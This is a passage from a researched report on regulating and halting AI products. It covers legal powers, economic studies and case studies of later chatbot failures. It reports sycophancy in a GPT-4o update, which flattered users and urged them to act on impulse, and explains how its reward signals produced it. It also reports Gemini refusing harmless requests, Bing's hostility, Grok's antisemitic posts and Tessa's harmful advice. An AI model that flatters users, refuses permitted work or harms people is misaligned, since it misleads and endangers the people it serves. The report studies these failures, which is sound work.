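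California treated Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, more severely. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard and stopped, but then tried to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the suspension order from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023).

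On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate driverless cars. It reasoned that the taxi's movement after the collision suggested Cruise's cars "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a pedestrian is involved. It would treat their continued operation as an unreasonable risk until it could determine whether they were safe. It applied the same reasoning to the test cars, although the car that dragged the woman belonged to the passenger service. This comes close to what the petitioners wanted for Bing, since the department did not wait to find out how often the fault would occur, but it acted only after a serious injury.

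The department also objected that Cruise had withheld information. In a meeting the day after the accident, officials saw a video that ended when the car first stopped. They learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the department the whole video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Even by that account, officials could easily have left the meeting without knowing about the dragging.

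Before the accident, complaints about the pace of Cruise's expansion had not led to a halt. The city had asked a state agency to make driverless cars meet safety requirements before allowing more of them, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), but the agency approved the expansion anyway. After a crash between a Cruise taxi and a fire truck, a different agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles, asked the company to halve its active fleet, as InsideEVs reported. It suspended the permits only after the dragging, which caused a serious injury that the company seemed to have concealed.

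The suspension had no fixed length. California's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that Cruise would get its permits back only once it met the department's requirements, though it could keep testing with a safety driver. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their collision software, but the permits stayed suspended. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before the driverless service returned to California.

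### The test for consumer products

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with most household goods. It can require a company to stop selling a product and offer a repair, replacement or refund if the product presents a "substantial product hazard". govinfo's *Substantial product hazards* gives the definition. A product qualifies if it breaks a safety rule in a way that creates a substantial risk of injury. It also qualifies if it has a defect that creates such a risk because of:

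- the pattern of the defect
- the number of defective products on the market
- the severity of the risk
- some other factor, since the list ends with "or otherwise".

Under the Commission's rules, even one faulty product on the market can be enough to justify action if the injury it might cause is serious or likely. The rules, as reproduced by Lexaris, also require companies to report such defects to the Commission, which therefore doesn't have to rely on customers posting complaints in a forum.

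Bing's chatbot would have easily met parts of this test, because the same kind of hostility appeared in many conversations and a million people had access within weeks. But because insults are not injuries, the case for a halt would have depended on Margaret Mitchell's worry that the chatbot might persuade a vulnerable person to harm themselves. That harm would have been severe, but nobody knew how likely it was. The law also may not cover chatbots at all. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* notes that the law's definition of a consumer product is broad, but the definition refers to "articles", and a service on a website may not be one.

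The phrase "or otherwise" might allow the Commission to consider that a company had rushed its testing, but the Commission would still have to find a defect and a substantial risk of injury.

### The EU AI Act in late 2026

The European Union now has a law written for AI. Its *Article 79*, *Article 82* and *Article 93* contain the powers to stop a product. A "high-risk" system has a sensitive use, such as hiring or credit assessment. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, can do many different tasks.

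| Article | Who can act, and on what | What they have to find | What they can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | National authorities, on AI systems | The system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and breaks the Act | Correction, withdrawal or recall, within 15 working days at most |
| 82 | National authorities, on high-risk systems | The system complies with the Act but still presents a risk | Measures that remove the risk |
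| 93 | The European Commission, on general-purpose models | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Compliance, restriction, withdrawal or recall; also steps to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious concern about one |

Withdrawal stops a company from supplying a product to anyone new, while a recall can also disable it for existing users. A recall is therefore the closest measure in the Act to a product pause. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures against a model. The Commission can first hold talks with the company and make the company's promises binding. Article 93 uses the word "request", but a company that ignores one can be fined.

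A regulator that can stop a product only for breaking a rule cannot stop one whose danger the rules have missed. The 737 MAX exposed this problem, and Article 82 addresses it. In February 2019 an internal FAA review found that Boeing had complied with the regulations on MCAS, and the second crash came a month later.

These powers are new, and part of the law behind them is not yet in effect. National authorities have had theirs since 2 August 2026, when the Commission also became able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. But an amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new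 dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. The regulation also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, a larger enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

Gary Marcus and Michelle Rempel Garner wanted to pause wide deployment until there was an effective framework. If that had meant waiting for the high-risk requirements, the pause would have lasted nearly five years.

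### Whether any of these laws names haste

The tests for halting aircraft, cars and consumer products concern the danger to people, and none of them lists a hurried launch as a ground for stopping a product. A company may rush to release a product before its competitors do, as long as the product is safe.

Some of the laws do cover particular shortcuts. The FDA can withdraw a drug's accelerated approval if the company has not carried out the promised trials, even when nobody has shown that the drug is harmful. California can suspend a driverless permit if a company has misrepresented safety information. The EU requires the makers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and test how they respond to deliberate misuse, so a company that skips this to meet a launch date has broken the law. Italy's order against ChatGPT was similar, since the missing privacy notice was enough to justify it.

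In these cases the regulator doesn't have to prove that the shortcut made the product dangerous, because someone had already decided that the check was important enough to require. When Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, regulators had no comparable ground to act, because the board was only a private arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Repairing a chatbot

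Microsoft could change its chatbot for every user within hours, and it limited conversations to five turns the day after Kevin Roose published his conversation with it. Merck could not repair Vioxx because the drug itself was dangerous, and Boeing had to modify hundreds of aircraft. Their regulators often had to choose between a dangerous product and no product. Microsoft's ability to make changes so quickly is a strong argument for repairing a chatbot while it stays in service, as carmakers do with cars in most recalls.

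But a quick change may not fix the fault. Boeing's revised software worked in simulators, but in January 2020 the flight control computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly after engineers installed it, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported. Boeing discovered this while the airliners were grounded, whereas Microsoft was testing its changes on the public. A new version of a language model can also behave differently in conversations unrelated to the fault its developers meant to fix.

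Remote control also makes a short pause easier. A company can switch off a chatbot, as Microsoft did with Tay and Meta did with Galactica, then test a new version and switch it back on a day later. An airline can't do that with a fleet of aircraft. So being able to repair a chatbot quickly weakens the case for a long halt much more than the case for a brief one.

### Waiting for evidence

The FAA could ask for data before grounding the 737 MAX because people and equipment were in place to supply it. Satellites had tracked the flights, investigators were searching the wreckage, and aircraft carry flight recorders. An independent board monitored the patients in the Vioxx trial. California had permits it could suspend, and the car that had dragged the pedestrian was equipped with cameras.

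Nobody outside Microsoft had anything comparable for Bing. The chatbot needed no licence, no investigator had a right to its records, and only Microsoft knew how many conversations had turned hostile. Deepa Gupta complained from India on a support forum, where nobody had a legal duty to investigate.

Aviation's records can fail too. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. A third pilot in the cockpit worked out that they should cut power to the part MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but left out that step, so the next crew didn't learn of it. Still, there was a log, and investigators could later establish what had gone wrong.

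Some of the harm from chatbots would also be as hard to detect as the harm from Vioxx. A threat in a transcript plainly comes from the chatbot, but a suicide can have many causes, and among millions of users some will die by suicide whatever the chatbot writes. To find out whether a chatbot makes suicide more common, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. No law required Microsoft to do that before or after the launch.

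The lack of known injuries was therefore less reassuring about Bing than it would have been about an airliner, so the evidence that its release was rushed mattered more.

Regulators can now get more information about AI models, at least in Europe. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to the model itself, including its source code, according to Lawfare. The makers of the most powerful models also have to report serious incidents. An official with similar powers over Bing in February 2023 could have asked Microsoft how often its chatbot threatened people and checked the answer against the company's records.

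## What a halt costs and what can be learned without one

An official who wanted to switch off Bing's chatbot while experts examined it would have had to guess what its users would lose. The best measurements of such a loss come from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable from 31 March to 28 April 2023. OpenAI cut off users in Italy almost without warning but kept the service running in neighbouring countries, so economists could compare the two groups of users.

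### Software developers

Programmers were the easiest people to study because many of them work in public on GitHub, a website that stores code and records the time of every change. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. On the first two working days of the block, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to release a finished version of their software, but they then recovered. The drop was from a low base, as only about 2.4% of such users released anything on a typical day. Three other measures of their activity did not change significantly.

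Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 GitHub users, adds Spain, and compares the four working days before the block with the four after it. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italians' output, though Italians did resolve fewer reported problems. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be active on the first two working days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Beginners may have been losing more time to ChatGPT's mistakes than they gained from its help, or it may have been distracting them.

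In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) objected that a few days is too short to judge by. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. During the block, Italian users' output of new projects, code changes and proposed changes fell 6.4% relative to users in France and Portugal, and they took up new programming languages 8.4% less. When ChatGPT came back, they reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6% more.

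The longer study is the better guide to a halt that lasts for weeks, but the loss it found is modest. The average Italian in the sample recorded about 5.9 productive actions a week, so a 6.4% loss is roughly one and a half actions over the whole block. The studies also differ on beginners, who lost the most output in the longer study but briefly gained in the shorter one. Both studies cover only public code, so they can't show what happened inside companies.

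The figures may also understate the harm of a halt, because many Italians got round the block. On the block's first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a scale of 100, than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated they would have been without it. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that disguises where its users are, rose by about 9% that week. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries that prohibit it than elsewhere. This suggests that prohibition does little to stop them, though it doesn't show that prohibition encourages them. If Microsoft had switched off Bing's chatbot everywhere, users couldn't have reached it through a VPN, but they could have switched to ChatGPT, just as Italian programmers could still use GitHub's assistant, Copilot.

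### Share prices

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied how investors responded to Italy's block of ChatGPT. They sorted Italian companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do, and matched them with companies elsewhere in Europe that were in the same industry and had similar size and profitability. During the block, shares in the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than shares in the less exposed ones. The effect was largest for smaller and newer companies.

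The 9% is the gap between two groups of companies. The value of the Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

The loss is also too large to be the value of four weeks' lost work. A company whose shares sell for 15 times its annual profit would lose only about half a per cent of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Investors may have feared that Italy would go on restricting AI, and Bertomeu and colleagues note that the exposed companies did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. If that fear explains the loss, much of it came from surprise and not knowing what the regulator would do next, so a halt with published terms and an end date should cost less. But something unrelated to ChatGPT could also have hurt those companies that spring.

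The abstract of the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), omits the 9% and instead reports that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. This comparison is more convincing because both groups of analysts were following the same businesses.

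Unplanned outages give a rough idea of the effects of a halt. According to SMU, a university in Singapore, trading in American shares fell by roughly 10% while ChatGPT was down. Some investors evidently relied on it, although delaying a trade until the service returns does much less harm than never making it.

### What users gain and lose

Losing access to a chatbot can have benefits. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and blocked more than 30 such products on their computers. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Some had started asking friends and colleagues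 questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. They spent about as much time working as before, though the researchers did not measure how much they got done.

Everyone in the experiment had agreed to stop using AI for $40 a week, so it left out the people who would have missed AI the most. A company that switched off its chatbot would cut off those people too.

Some of those people can be badly hurt by a halt. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when companies changed or shut down chatbots that people used for companionship, and compared what users posted on Reddit before and after. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. The reaction was generally worse when the change cut off the relationship and when the company gave users little help with the transition. The size of the effect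 is uncertain, because the researchers mostly picked changes that had already provoked complaints, and a post about suicide is not a suicide attempt. The finding still complicates Margaret Mitchell's argument for protecting vulnerable users from Bing, because the people most at risk from a chatbot's replies may also suffer most when it disappears. This problem was small for Bing's preview, which was only a week old, but it grows the longer a company waits to halt a system.

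### Learning by waiting

A halt also affects how quickly people find out whether a product is dangerous. Economists have built two models of this, which lead to nearly opposite recommendations because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn.

In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, industries can switch one by one to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. It may turn out to do serious damage, and if it does, some of the industries that switched will be unable to go back. Nobody knows at first whether it is harmful, but each year without a disaster makes that less likely. If $\mu_0$ is the initial probability that the technology is harmful and $\lambda$ is the rate at which a hidden harm would come to light, the probability after $t$ years without a disaster is

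$$\mu(t) = \frac{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{1 - \mu_0 + \mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}$$

This formula leaves out the number of people using the technology. Its key assumption is therefore that society learns just as fast by waiting as by adopting. On that assumption, society should start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and let the others wait.

In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, a hidden harm takes 20 years on average to appear, and half the industries that adopt the technology can't stop using it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. The more productive technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows with its abilities and a short delay matters less when future gains are so large.

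This supports waiting for decades far more than it supports a short pause. With the same numbers, waiting six months would lower the probability of harm only from 20% to about 19.6%.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people about a technology's dangers, which could justify trying it in a few industries first. They also acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

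### Learning by use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) made the opposite assumption, that people can discover harm only by using the technology. His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit $b$ in each period but does damage $d$, which is larger than $b$, if the technology is harmful, again with probability $\mu$. The chance of discovering the harm is 50% if half of the possible users adopt a harmful technology in the first period, and 100% if all of them do.

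Suppose that society can drop the technology once it knows about the harm. Adopting it fully in the first period is worth $b - \mu d$ on average. It also reveals the truth, so society will keep the technology in the second period only if it is harmless, which is worth $b$ with probability $1 - \mu$. If $\delta$ is the weight given to the second period, adoption is worthwhile when

$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad \mu < \frac{(1+\delta)b}{d + \delta b}$$

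The 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the last denominator, apparently by mistake. With invented values of 1 for $b$, 5 for $d$ and 0.9 for $\delta$, someone who ignored learning would adopt the technology only if the chance of harm was below 20%. Counting the value of learning raises that limit to about 32%. Between the two limits, adopting the technology brings a loss on average in the first period, but what society learns is worth the loss.

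If society can't reverse its decision to adopt AI, an optimist should adopt it more slowly than if there were no prospect of learning more. A pessimist may still want a little adoption to find out how harmful AI is. Gans concludes that a pause is "not necessarily a cautious approach", because it can delay the discovery of harm as well as the harm itself.

### Which model fits a search chatbot

Gans's model fits Bing's chatbot better than Acemoglu and Lensman's does, because people found the chatbot's faults by using it and Microsoft could have gone back to ordinary search within a day. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions suit technologies that are hard to abandon once schools or whole industries depend on them.

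But Gans's model overestimates how many users a company needs to find a fault. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 has a 63% chance of affecting at least one person in a preview with 10,000 users, and is almost certain to do so with 100,000. Another 900,000 users would teach the company very little more about that fault, though they would help it find one that affects one user in a million, which has only about a 10% chance of turning up among 100,000. So learning by use is a good argument for a small preview, but a much weaker one for Microsoft's decision to keep adding users after it had found the fault. By then it also had the transcripts, which its engineers could have studied with the chatbot switched off.

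The model also assumes that harm stops when adoption stops. Microsoft could withdraw a chatbot, but a suicide it had contributed to would be permanent. So even a product that is easy to withdraw can call for some of the caution that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the trial's results to allow public release or order withdrawal. They prefer this to a tax on the harm an AI product may do, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them expects. In Bing's preview, no outside body decided between public release and withdrawal.

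In both models, haste raises $\mu$, the initial probability of harm. It can also weaken learning by use, as may have happened when the complaint from India went unheeded.

### Between full service and shutdown

Both models treat adoption as a single quantity, but a company can restrict a chatbot in several ways. In *Deployment corrections*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed a procedure for dealing with dangers that appear after an AI model's release, with stages for preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), summarises the available corrections as a spectrum that ends in shutdown and notes that developers can combine them. The table applies these corrections to Bing. Microsoft imposed the conversation limits in February 2023; the other examples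 are only illustrations.

| Correction | What it could mean for Bing's chatbot | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the users | Admit nobody else from the waiting list | Accounts, and control over who has access |
| Limit the volume | Cap the turns in a conversation or a day | A count for each user |
| Limit the functions | Summarise search results but don't chat | Software that lets engineers turn off one part alone |
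| Limit the uses | Decline to act as a friend or partner | A tested way to recognise such conversations |
| Withdraw the model | Return everyone to ordinary search | A working fallback, and someone with authority to order the change |

These corrections address different faults. A cap on conversation length does little to prevent a false accusation in the first reply, and closing the waiting list does nothing for people who already have access. Limiting the functions would have come closest to what Mitchell suggested and kept the part of the product that most people presumably wanted from a search engine.

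None of this works well if the company starts preparing only after the fault appears. The 2024 follow-up calls for thresholds that trigger a correction, and for continuous logging and monitoring to show when the product has crossed one. Engineers also need to test each switch in advance, or they may discover in an emergency that turning off the chatbot also breaks the search page. Do and colleagues add preparations for users, such as telling them about a change and letting them export their data. They cite an experiment in which advance warning made the end of a conversation with an AI character feel like less of a loss. A company can't always give advance warning when the product is dangerous, but before launch it can write the notice and decide where to direct distressed users.

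This preparation is easy to skip in a rush because the product will work on launch day without it. A hurried company may therefore have a riskier chatbot and fewer ways to make it safer without switching it off. O'Brien and colleagues also discuss why a company might hesitate to use the corrections it has, including the harm to its business.

### A decision with invented numbers

The choice between these responses depends on how likely a serious fault is and how much harm it would do. Let $p$ be the probability of a serious fault and $H$ the harm it would cause. Every number in this example is invented, and the units are arbitrary. Suppose that a pause costs 10 and prevents all the harm, while a restriction costs 2 and leaves a fifth of the harm. The expected losses are

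$$\text{do nothing: } pH \qquad \text{restrict: } 2 + \frac{pH}{5} \qquad \text{pause: } 10$$

Restriction is better than doing nothing when $pH$ is above 2.5. A pause is better than doing nothing when $pH$ is above 10, but it is better than restriction only when $pH$ is above 40. The table uses the probabilities from the earlier example of 1,000 imaginary products: 5% for a new product in general, 14% for a rushed one, and 39% for a rushed one that also behaves erratically.

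| Harm $H$ | Probability $p$ | Do nothing | Restrict | Pause | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | Doing nothing and restriction tie |
| 50 | 14% | 7 | 3.4 | 10 | Restriction |
| 50 | 39% | 19.5 | 5.9 | 10 | Restriction |
| 500 | 5% | 25 | 7 | 10 | Restriction |
| 500 | 14% | 70 | 16 | 10 | Pause |
| 500 | 39% | 195 | 41 | 10 | Pause |

A pause is never the best choice when the harm is 50, even for a rushed product that behaves erratically, but when the harm is 500, learning that the release was rushed is enough by itself to change the best choice from restriction to a pause.

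Haste decides between restriction and a pause only when the harm $H$ is between about 290 and 800. Below that range, restriction is still better than a pause at 14%. Above it, a pause is already the best choice at 5%, before haste is considered. Someone who thinks the worst Bing could do was insult people would put $H$ far below the range, while someone who shares Mitchell's fear of a suicide might put it inside or above.

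The assumption that a pause prevents all the harm is optimistic. If the company doesn't find the fault while the product is offline, the harm is only postponed. If half of it returns with the product, a pause costs $10 + pH/2$, which is more than restriction costs for any $p$ and $H$. A pause is therefore worthwhile only if somebody uses it to find and repair the fault.

Restriction may also remove less than the assumed four-fifths of the harm, especially if the company prepared badly. If half the harm remains, a pause becomes better than restriction once $pH$ exceeds 16 instead of 40. A pause would then be the better choice for a product with a 39% chance of a fault and a harm of 50. Haste could therefore justify a pause by making the alternatives less effective as well as by making a fault more likely.

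The example also treats the decision as final, although a company can restrict its product, study the results and pause it a few days later. It leaves out what could be learned from further use, and it assumes the same loss whether a pause lasts a day or a year. The Italian studies can't provide estimates of that loss for Bing, because they measured the effects of losing a different product that people had already used for four months.

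Adding up the losses also hides who bears them. In a pause, Microsoft would lose customers and publicity, and millions of people on the waiting list would lose a little convenience. A serious fault would mainly harm a few vulnerable users, or people the chatbot defamed who had never used it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies adopt a dangerous technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, and the same reasoning applies to pausing one. Suppose that Microsoft would bear all the losses from a pause or restriction but only a tenth of the harm. It would then treat a harm of 500 as 50, and at 14% it would choose restriction even though a pause would be better overall.

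## What companies and governments did when later AI products misbehaved

A company that bears only part of the harm from its product is likely to act faster on faults that embarrass it than on faults that mostly hurt other people. Enough AI products have misbehaved in public since May 2023 to test this against what companies did, and to check whether anyone who halted a product cited a rushed release as the reason.

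### Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to Gemini, the chatbot formerly called Bard. Some users who asked for historical scenes got images that showed, for instance, German soldiers of the Second World War as Black or Asian. About three weeks later, Google turned off the generation of images of people and left the rest of Gemini running.

Raghavan (2024) explained the fault for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people, so that requests for a football player would not always produce someone of the same ethnicity, but it had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before Google let the model generate images of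 people again.

Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate images of people six months later, on 28 August, starting with paying subscribers writing in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions a new image model, better test sets and more red teaming. Google also ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable people and any images of minors.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said that Google had "definitely messed up" and that it was "mostly due to not thorough testing", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*. This is the closest anyone came to admitting haste in these cases, but Brin did not say that anyone had cut the testing short to meet a deadline. Google had already paused the feature by then because the pictures were wrong.

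### Apple's news summaries

Some newer iPhones had an optional AI feature that condensed several notifications into one, including alerts from news apps. In December 2024 it turned a BBC alert into the false statement that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained that month. Apple replied in January by promising an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. After more criticism and an error in a summary of Washington Post news, Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps. It kept the summaries for other apps and displayed them in italics.

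Apple's delay in withdrawing the feature fits the expectation fairly well. The false headlines appeared next to the BBC's logo, so the BBC's reputation suffered first, and Apple withdrew the feature only after critics began to blame Apple.

Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, thought the episode showed the dangers of rushing out new features. But it made the feature's return depend on accuracy, saying Apple should wait until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. That standard would have kept the summaries off indefinitely.

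Apple chose an easier condition for bringing back its news summaries, which returned on 22 July 2025 in a test version of its next operating system, according to AppleInsider. Users had to turn them on and saw a red warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning, as 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reported. The warning is reasonable for readers, who can decide whether to accept the risk, but it does less to protect news organisations or anyone a false headline accuses of a crime.

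Other companies also pulled back new features. In June 2024 Microsoft delayed the wide release of Recall, a Windows feature that took frequent screenshots of a user's work and at first stored them unencrypted. Google had reportedly cut back the AI summaries in its search results. Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* attributed both launches to competition and argued that the flaws were predictable. The search summaries had been inaccurate throughout months of public testing, so Google had time to find the problem but launched them widely without fixing it.

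### Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa that was meant to take people through a programme on body image. On 29 May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell posted that it had advised her to count calories and aim for a daily deficit, which is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down the next day. It said the chatbot "may have given information that was harmful" and unrelated to the programme.

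Researchers had designed Tessa to give replies that people had written in advance. Cass, the company that ran it, later added generative AI, and NEDA told NPR that nobody had consulted it about the change. Cass replied that its contract allowed the upgrade. NEDA therefore could not explain or fix Tessa's behaviour, and it does not seem to have brought the chatbot back.

NEDA switched off its chatbot because of one person's screenshots, and nobody had to show how many users had received such advice. It did so because the possible harm was severe, but also because a small charity lost little revenue by switching a chatbot off. Its users may have lost more, because NEDA was about to close its telephone helpline, and the chatbot and the helpline staff were gone within days of each other.

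### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 29 April OpenAI had restored the previous version.

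OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. OpenAI updates its models using reinforcement learning, which scores each reply by combining several reward signals, such as whether the reply is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

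A simplified example with invented numbers shows how two harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose the total score is

$$R = (1-w)\,q + w\,a$$

where $q$ measures a reply's quality, $a$ measures how much users approve of it and $w$ is the weight on approval. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering reply gets the higher total only if $w$ is above one third. If two separate changes would each raise $w$ from 0 to 0.2, an engineer who tried either one alone would find that the candid reply still won, by 0.74 to 0.66. With both changes $w$ is 0.4, and flattery wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

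OpenAI tested the finished update, and the automated tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of people using the old version, and the users seemed to like the new one. But some of the expert testers who talked to the model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the favourable figures, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

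The favourable A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the test relied partly on the same kind of feedback, so a model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well on it.

OpenAI's launch rules also gave the testers little power. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned deliberate misuse, although OpenAI also checked replies about subjects such as suicide and health. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

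OpenAI watched users' reactions over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because it did not want to destabilise the service. Users could keep using ChatGPT throughout. OpenAI could act so quickly because it had a working older version to return to, while Microsoft would have had to send Bing's users back to ordinary search.

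Rolling back an update makes a product only as safe as its earlier version. For the families now suing OpenAI over GPT-4o, rolling back the April update returned users to a product that was already dangerous. Adam Raine died about two weeks before that update, so it can't have contributed to his death.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only an expert's impression and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised:

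- tests for sycophancy in the launch process
- an optional early trial, in some cases, for users willing to give direct feedback
- announcements of even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

These rules address the right problem, because testers' unease can now stop a release. But OpenAI did not say how much unease is enough or who decides, so a manager who wants to launch can still dismiss the objection as too vague.

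OpenAI did not say that it had rushed the update. The update meets part of the definition of a rushed release if the testers' remarks count as a warning that managers overruled, but there is no evidence that a deadline or a rival determined when it came out. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate what the testers had noticed. OpenAI had limited testing before GPT-4o's launch to a week, but the better documented failure came from this later update, which it had tested in the usual way.

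### Grok's praise for Hitler

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of his social network X can bring it into public discussions. In early July 2025 Musk promoted an update that would "significantly" improve Grok. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes without provocation, and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI's explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was that a change late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. In a thread full of extremist posts, the result was another extremist post. Bing's chatbot had also copied its users' tone, but xAI had explicitly told Grok to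 do so.

The faulty version of Grok ran for 16 hours, as long as Microsoft's Tay had lasted in 2016. xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, investigated and then stopped Grok's public replies. People could still talk to it privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. By the weekend xAI had removed the old instructions, reorganised the software, apologised and let Grok resume posting. It also promised to publish Grok's hidden instructions so that outsiders could look for similar mistakes.

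xAI did not admit to haste, but it did not explain why nobody had caught the change before it went live either. A few test questions in a hostile thread would probably have revealed it. That points to a skipped check, though only xAI could say whether anyone skipped it to save time.

A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content on 9 July for a different reason. *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (The Star, 2025) reports that the authorities objected to content insulting President Erdogan, modern Turkey's founder Atatürk and religious values. Bianet reported that X had not enforced a later order against Grok's account. A government with the power to halt a dangerous chatbot may also be able to halt one that insults the president, so it matters that the law states the permitted grounds narrowly.

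### The countries that blocked Grok

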